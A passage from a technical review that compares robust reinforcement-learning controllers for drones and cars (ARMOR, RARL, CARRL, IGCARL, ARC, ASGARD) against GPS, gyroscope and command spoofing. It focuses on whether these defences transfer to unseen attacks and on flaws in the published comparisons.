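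Certificates could be more useful after state reconstruction, which leaves the controller with a much smaller error. The designer would then need a proven upper bound on that error, and SpecGuard's experiments do not provide one.

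## Results on attacks the controller was not trained on

Certificates cover only small biases, so the evidence on unseen spoofing attacks comes from experiments. The most direct test on a vehicle comes from Dash and colleagues, who proposed the drone controller ARMOR in 2025 as an alternative to adversarial training. They trained ARMOR and a version of RARL on attacks against one sensor, then attacked a different sensor. RARL completed almost no missions, while ARMOR completed at least half.

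### How ARMOR learns

The first of ARMOR's two training stages uses a network called the teacher encoder. It receives 12 numbers describing the drone's state (position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates) and a description of the attack that only a simulator can supply. The description consists of the sensor under attack, the corrupted readings, the size of the bias and the duration. For example, if the GPS reports an x position of 95 metres and the description lists a bias of −5 metres along that axis, the teacher encoder has enough information to calculate that the drone is really at 100 metres.

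The teacher compresses all this into a summary of 20 numbers, each with a variance that indicates its uncertainty. It is trained to produce summaries from which a second network can reconstruct the inputs and a classifier can identify the kind of attack under way. Meanwhile, a PPO controller learns to fly from the summary alone, so it cannot come to depend directly on the raw readings.

A real drone has no description of the attack. The second stage therefore trains a student encoder, an LSTM network, to produce the same summary from the last 200 sets of readings. It minimizes

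(student's summary − teacher's summary)² + (action from student's summary − action from teacher's summary)² + penalty for misidentifying the attack

The middle term is there because two numerically close summaries can still produce different commands. The controller does not change during this stage. In flight, it acts on the student's summaries, without the teacher.

The student still cannot distinguish situations that produce identical readings. Suppose one number in the summary should be 0 when the GPS is accurate and 1 when it is 5 metres off, and a particular history is equally likely in both cases. The student learns to output 0.5 because that minimises the squared error, but the controller may never have trained with that value. Dash and colleagues included the variances so that the controller could adjust its behaviour when the summary is uncertain.

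ARMOR trains on falsified readings, so it resembles adversarial training with a scripted attacker. It has no second learner searching for the controller's weaknesses, and Dash and colleagues list the computation this saves as one of its main advantages. In their experiments, RARL needed nearly 1.2 million time steps to reach a reward of about 2,100 under attack, while ARMOR's teacher needed fewer than 600,000. The student took about as long as the teacher. If the two stages run one after the other, the total is close to RARL's, although the student's steps may take less computation because it only has to copy the teacher.

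Without attacks, ARMOR earned about the same reward as an ordinary PPO controller and flew as well as a conventional controller. Its protection therefore did little or no harm to attack-free performance, whereas CARRL's made the car slower.

### Results on familiar attacks

All of ARMOR's results come from one simulated quadcopter. The table gives the percentage of missions that succeeded, then the percentage that ended in a crash. HRP (hybrid recovery policy) is an earlier method that uses a learned controller in unsafe zones and a conventional one elsewhere.

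| Attack | HRP | RARL | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 40 / 50 | 82 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Gyroscope | 32 / 60 | 78 / 0 | 83 / 0 |
| Accelerometer | 30 / 50 | 80 / 0 | 83 / 0 |
| Magnetometer | 62 / 15 | 92 / 0 | 94 / 0 |
| Optical flow | 46 / 30 | 83 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Stealthy GPS | 58.5 / 22 | 63.2 / 18.4 | 80.7 / 0 |

On the five ordinary attacks, RARL was only 2 to 7 percentage points behind ARMOR, and neither crashed. Under GPS spoofing, both kept the drone's average position error to 0.1 metres. An unprotected PPO controller crashed in every mission under the GPS and gyroscope attacks, so adversarial training worked well here against the attacks it was meant for.

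In 13% of its missions under GPS attack, ARMOR failed without crashing. This is puzzling because its position error was low and a mission counts as a success if the drone finishes within 5 metres of its goal. Some of these drones may have run out of time, but Dash and colleagues do not explain the failures.

The stealthy attacks are the GPS ramps and staircases described earlier, with biases in the same range as the ordinary attacks. RARL's success rate is 19 points lower than under ordinary GPS spoofing, and the vehicles it controls start to crash. ARMOR's success rate is 6 points lower. Dash and colleagues attribute ARMOR's advantage to its history of readings, which lets it detect a gradual trend. It is unclear whether the stealthy attacks were new to either system, because the ordinary GPS attack is already a drift and the stealthy tests changed its pattern slightly at most.

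### Results on a new sensor

For the main test of transfer, Dash and colleagues trained new versions of both controllers on attacks against a single sensor. The figures are again the percentages of successes and crashes.

| Trained on | Tested on | RARL | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 0 / 60 | 60 / 0 |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 0 / 75 | 50 / 10 |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 5 / 70 | 70 / 5 |
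| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 5 / 80 | 55 / 8 |

These results support Dash and colleagues' objection that adversarial training prepares a controller only for the attacks it has encountered. A RARL controller trained on GPS attacks completed no missions under gyroscope attacks, while one trained on gyroscope attacks completed 78%, so the task was possible. ARMOR also did worse when the attacked sensor was new to it, scoring 23 points lower under gyroscope attacks and 17 points lower under GPS attacks than in the tests with familiar attacks.

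When the attack hit a sensor that had not been attacked in training, RARL crashed in 60% to 70% of missions, whereas the unprotected controller crashed in 100% under either attack. RARL's training therefore prevented some crashes, but it did not get the drone to its goal. The earlier example of the two blended position estimates suggests that training against attacks on one sensor could make attacks on another more dangerous. This test cannot show whether it does, because training could not have raised the unprotected controller's 100% crash rate.

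Each controller faced a new attack pattern as well as a new sensor, because the GPS attacks drift slowly while the gyroscope attacks swing back and forth. Testing the GPS-trained controllers on GPS attacks that swing back and forth would have shown how much of the loss came from the pattern. There are also 20 ways to train on one of the five sensors and test on another, and Dash and colleagues tested only two.

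ARMOR did worse when two sensors were attacked, which Dash and colleagues attribute to compounding errors. Its success rate was 10 to 15 percentage points lower than with one new sensor, and it crashed in 8% to 10% of missions. SpecGuard also did worse with two spoofed sensors, as described earlier, even though it had been trained on attacks on each one separately.

### Whether the comparison with RARL is fair

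RARL's original attacker applied forces to a robot's body and left its sensor readings accurate. To train RARL on GPS or gyroscope manipulation, Dash and colleagues must have replaced those forces with false readings, but they do not explain how. They also do not give a bound on the attacker's perturbations or say whether the attacker could choose how they changed over time. A year later, the ASGARD paper by Salehi and Pattabiraman, from the same laboratory, still described RARL's attacker as applying external forces.

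These details could change the result considerably, because a bound that is too small or too large weakens the training. ARMOR, by contrast, trained on attacks from the same software tool that produced the test attacks, which probably gave it an advantage on the familiar tests.

Memory is a more serious problem for the comparison. ARMOR uses 200 past readings, while Dash and colleagues describe no memory in their RARL controller. In the robot experiments described earlier, adding memory to ATLA raised its worst-case reward on all four robots. ARMOR's advantage could therefore come from the teacher, the history of readings, or both. Dash and colleagues tested a controller without an encoder, but removing the encoder removes both the teacher and the history. A better comparison would give an LSTM controller the same 200 readings and the same scripted attacks, but no teacher. ATLA with memory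 would be the natural choice for a similar comparison with a learned attacker.

Dash and colleagues do not report how many missions each percentage is based on. With 100 missions per controller, the 5-point difference under familiar GPS attacks would be about one standard error, which is too small to distinguish from chance. That difference would reach two standard errors only with roughly 420 missions per controller. The differences on new sensors are much larger. Even with only 20 missions per controller, chance would produce a result as extreme as 0% against 60% less than once in 10,000 times.

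Even with many test missions, one bad training run could account for RARL's failure if Dash and colleagues tested only one RARL controller for each row of the table. They averaged the training curves over five random starting points but do not say whether the test results also cover all five.

The tests are good evidence that one version of RARL failed badly when the sensor and pattern of the attack changed. They are weaker evidence that training against a learned attacker caused the failure, because they do not separate its effect from that of the lack of memory. No one trained a new attacker against the finished ARMOR controller, either. Such an attacker could search for sequences of biases that the student mistakes for normal flight, which scripted attacks would find only by chance.

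### A related test on commands

Salehi and Pattabiraman later ran similar tests with attacks on a drone's commands rather than its sensors. Their system, ASGARD, extends ARMOR's teacher and student with a network that corrects commands before they reach the motors. The results show how easy it is to misread a test of transfer to new attacks.

ARMOR was trained only on attacks against the pitch command, which moves the drone forwards and backwards. Under attacks on the gain command, which scales the drone's overall speed, it completed 80% of missions. An unprotected controller completed 64% under the same attacks, so most of ARMOR's success there is not evidence that its training transferred. Under attacks on the roll command, which moves the drone sideways, ARMOR completed 18% and the unprotected controller 19%.

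Transfer can also work much better in one direction than in the other. ASGARD completed 91% of missions when it trained on pitch and faced attacks on gain, but only 44% in the reverse case. Its averages over the three commands it had not trained on do not show this difference, at 77% after training on pitch and 74% after training on gain. The same could happen with sensors, so ARMOR's two pairs are a small sample.

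### New attacks on the left-turn cars

None of the car studies described here trained a controller on attacks against some physical sensors and then tested it on attacks against a different sensor. In the tests of IGCARL and CARRL, the attacker alters the same 26 processed numbers as in training but chooses the alterations differently.

Fan and colleagues tested IGCARL with two simpler methods of altering the readings. The first shifts the observation in the direction that changes the car's action fastest, in a direction at right angles to that, or in a mixture of the two:

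false observation = true observation + β₁ × (direction of steepest change) + β₂ × (direction at right angles)

One attack shifts the controller's input by a total length of at most 0.1, exploiting the controller's sensitivity at one moment without planning ahead. It changed IGCARL's action by at most 0.1 in the cases tested. The other test adds random noise with a length of 0.05. This noise changed IGCARL's action by at most 0.15, but changed DARRL's by more than 0.2 in a few cases.

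Neither test reports collisions, so the results measure how steady the controller is, but not how safely it drives. TD3, an ordinary learning algorithm, was the steadiest of Fan and colleagues' baselines in the gradient test, but it completed only 5.33% of journeys against IGCARL's learned attacker with a bound of 0.05.

The tests also measure how steady the controller's actions are, which IGCARL's training directly rewards. Its consistency constraint limits the typical change in action to about 0.1. It is reassuring that this steadiness extends to alterations from a different source, but a good result should be expected after such training.

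The random noise was also much milder than the training attacks. Noise of length 0.05 spread over 26 numbers moves each by about 0.01, whereas the training attacker could move every one by 0.05. The gradient test is harder to compare because the size of each change depends on how the shift is distributed. If it is spread evenly, each number moves by about 0.02, but if it falls on a single number, that number moves by 0.1, twice the largest training bound.

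The two results appear inconsistent. A small shift in the direction of steepest change should have the largest effect, yet random noise of half the length produced a larger maximum change in IGCARL's action. Most likely, the gradient test missed the situations in which the controller is most sensitive, because it used only five observations from one journey. The noise test may also have measured some of the controller's own randomness in choosing actions.

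### From five attacks to continuous attacks

CARRL's test measures collisions. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* removes the training attacker's limit of five strikes, so the attacker can falsify the readings at every step. The paper compares CARRL with HFRRL (high-frequency robust reinforcement learning), the version of CARRL trained against continuous attacks like this one. CARRL itself had not trained against attacks this frequent.

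CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower than HFRRL's, and its success rate was 6.5% lower. The paper treats these results as evidence that defending a few critical moments produces general robustness. The lower collision rate is impressive for a controller that was never trained under continuous attack, but the two figures together suggest that more of CARRL's runs ended with neither a collision nor success.

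A journey can end in success, in a collision, or by running out of time before the car reaches its target lane. If both figures are differences in percentage points, as CARRL's headline figure is, the share of journeys that ran out of time must have been about 33 points higher for CARRL than for HFRRL (26.83 + 6.5). Under the five-strike attacks, none of CARRL's journeys ran out of time, since its successes and collisions add up to 100%. Continuous false readings therefore seem to have left many of its cars waiting or moving too slowly to finish the turn.

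The published rates show that CARRL avoided more collisions under continuous attack, but not that it could still drive. Waiting is usually better than crashing, but the rates do not distinguish a car that stays behind the junction, which may be perfectly safe, from one that stops halfway through a left turn and blocks oncoming traffic.

The change in attack was also fairly narrow, since the attacker had the same goal, altered the same numbers and used the same gradient method to calculate the false readings. CARRL's evaluation covers attacks that last longer than those in training, but not attacks on a sensor whose readings were never falsified in training.

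### New traffic with the same attacks

Both papers also report tests in which the traffic changed but the kind of attack did not. CARRL was trained with a 0.5 probability of a new vehicle arriving each second and tested with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In the lighter traffic, its success rate was 26.5 to 41.5 points higher than the best competing method's. In the heavier traffic, it completed nearly all journeys at a bound of 0.03 and more than half at 0.07.

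Fan and colleagues trained IGCARL at a traffic density of 0.5 and report testing it at 0.03 and 0.07, which are probably misprints for 0.3 and 0.7. With a 0.07 probability of a new vehicle each second, one would arrive about every 14 seconds and the road would be almost empty. But in the denser setting, the success rate of FNI, one of the safe-driving baselines, fell from around 80% to below 10% as the attacks grew stronger, which is hard to explain with so little traffic. IGCARL stayed fairly stable, and its success rate was about 10 points higher than DARRL's at an attack bound of 0.05.

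These results are useful because a defence that worked at only one traffic density would have little value. But like SpecGuard's move to high-rise buildings, they do not show how the controllers handle unseen attacks.

### New attackers against a finished controller

For a car, the clearest test with newly trained attackers is older and does not involve false readings. In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) trained a controller to follow a car driven by the attacker on a simulated motorway. The attacker earned more reward the closer the following car came, and limits on the speed and acceleration of the attacker's car kept every collision avoidable. With accurate readings, the follower could respond to what the car in front was really doing.

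The controller had first learned by imitating an expert driver. Kuutti and colleagues then trained it to make the attacker's learning task harder, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour:

controller's loss = −(attacker's loss) + λ × |new action − original action|

Kuutti and colleagues' main innovation was to train one controller against several attackers at once. Each attacker learned in its own copy of the simulation, so the attackers could find different tactics, while the controller learned from all of them. They then froze the controller and trained five new attackers against it. The table gives the average number of collisions while a new attacker trained for 2,500 journeys.

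| Controller's training | Collisions with new attackers |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 800 |
| One fixed attacker | 2,490 |
| One learning attacker | 1,150 |
| 5 learning attackers | 456 |
| 10 learning attackers | 224 |
| 25 learning attackers | 78 |
| 50 learning attackers | 320 |

Training against 25 attackers cut collisions by 90.25%. Training against a single attacker, even one that kept learning, made the controller worse than before any adversarial training. The controller trained against a fixed attacker collided in almost every journey against new attackers and had 55 collisions in ordinary driving, where the original controller had none. This is overfitting to one attacker, and tests against that attacker alone could easily have missed it.

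Training against more attackers did not always help. The total number of training journeys stayed at 2,500, so the controller had about 100 journeys with each attacker when there were 25, but only about 50 with each when there were 50. Kuutti and colleagues suggest that this gave the controller too little experience of each attacker, and that longer training might allow for more attackers.

The penalty for changing behaviour also mattered. Without it, a controller trained against one fixed attacker had no collisions when tested against new attackers, but it avoided them by hardly following the car in front. In ordinary driving, it stayed an average of 585 metres behind, compared with 57 metres for the original controller. The controller trained against 25 attackers kept the original distance.

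The 78 collisions include those from each new attacker's entire training, even the early journeys when it had learned very little. The first collision came after an average of 1,146 journeys. A fully trained attacker may therefore have caused collisions more often than the overall rate of about 3%. The new attackers also had the same goal, limits and learning algorithm as the old ones.

*ARC* therefore shows how to test a defence against spoofing, but it is not evidence that such a defence works, because the follower could see the danger and brake, whereas false readings can hide the danger completely. A natural extension would be to train against several attackers, each free to falsify different sensors. A controller trained against a single attacker can learn to rely completely on one sensor, and training against several attackers would remove the incentive to do so.

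In related later work on cars, *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) still trains the controller against hostile traffic. It argues against drawing every scenario with the same probability throughout training, because the controller's ability to handle each one keeps changing.

In *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on a simulated car's steering commands during lane changes and overtaking. In preliminary tests, adversarial training reduced some weaknesses but overfitted and relied on known attack patterns. An extension meant to help the controller adapt across attack scenarios had the same limitations. They therefore kept a conventional controller and added a learned correction that switches on only when a detector signals an attack. Their finding supports Dash and colleagues' objection for a second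 kind of vehicle, but the attacks again involved false commands rather than false sensor readings.

### The evidence on transfer

The table lists tests, all run in simulation, in which the attack differed in some way from those used in training. The last two rows involve no false sensor readings and are included for comparison.

| System | Vehicle | What was unseen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | Drone | A new sensor and pattern (GPS to gyroscope, or the reverse) | 0% and 5% success; 60% and 70% crashes |
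| RARL | Drone | Two sensors attacked together, neither used in training | 0% and 5% success; 75% and 80% crashes |
| ARMOR | Drone | A new sensor and pattern (GPS to gyroscope, or the reverse) | 60% and 70% success; 0% and 5% crashes |
| ARMOR | Drone | Two sensors attacked together, neither used in training | 50% and 55% success; 10% and 8% crashes |
| SpecGuard | Drones and rovers | GPS and gyroscope attacked together | Rule violations of 24%, against 13.5% overall under overt attacks |
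| IGCARL | Car | Gradient-based and random changes to the same 26 numbers | Action changed by at most 0.1 and 0.15; collisions not measured |
| CARRL | Car | Attacks at every step instead of at most five | 26.83% fewer collisions and 6.5% lower success than a version trained on continuous attacks |
| ARC | Car | New attackers driving the car in front | 78 collisions in 2,500 journeys, against 800 before adversarial training |
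| ASGARD | Drone | Attacks on a different command | 44% to 96% success, depending on the pair of commands |
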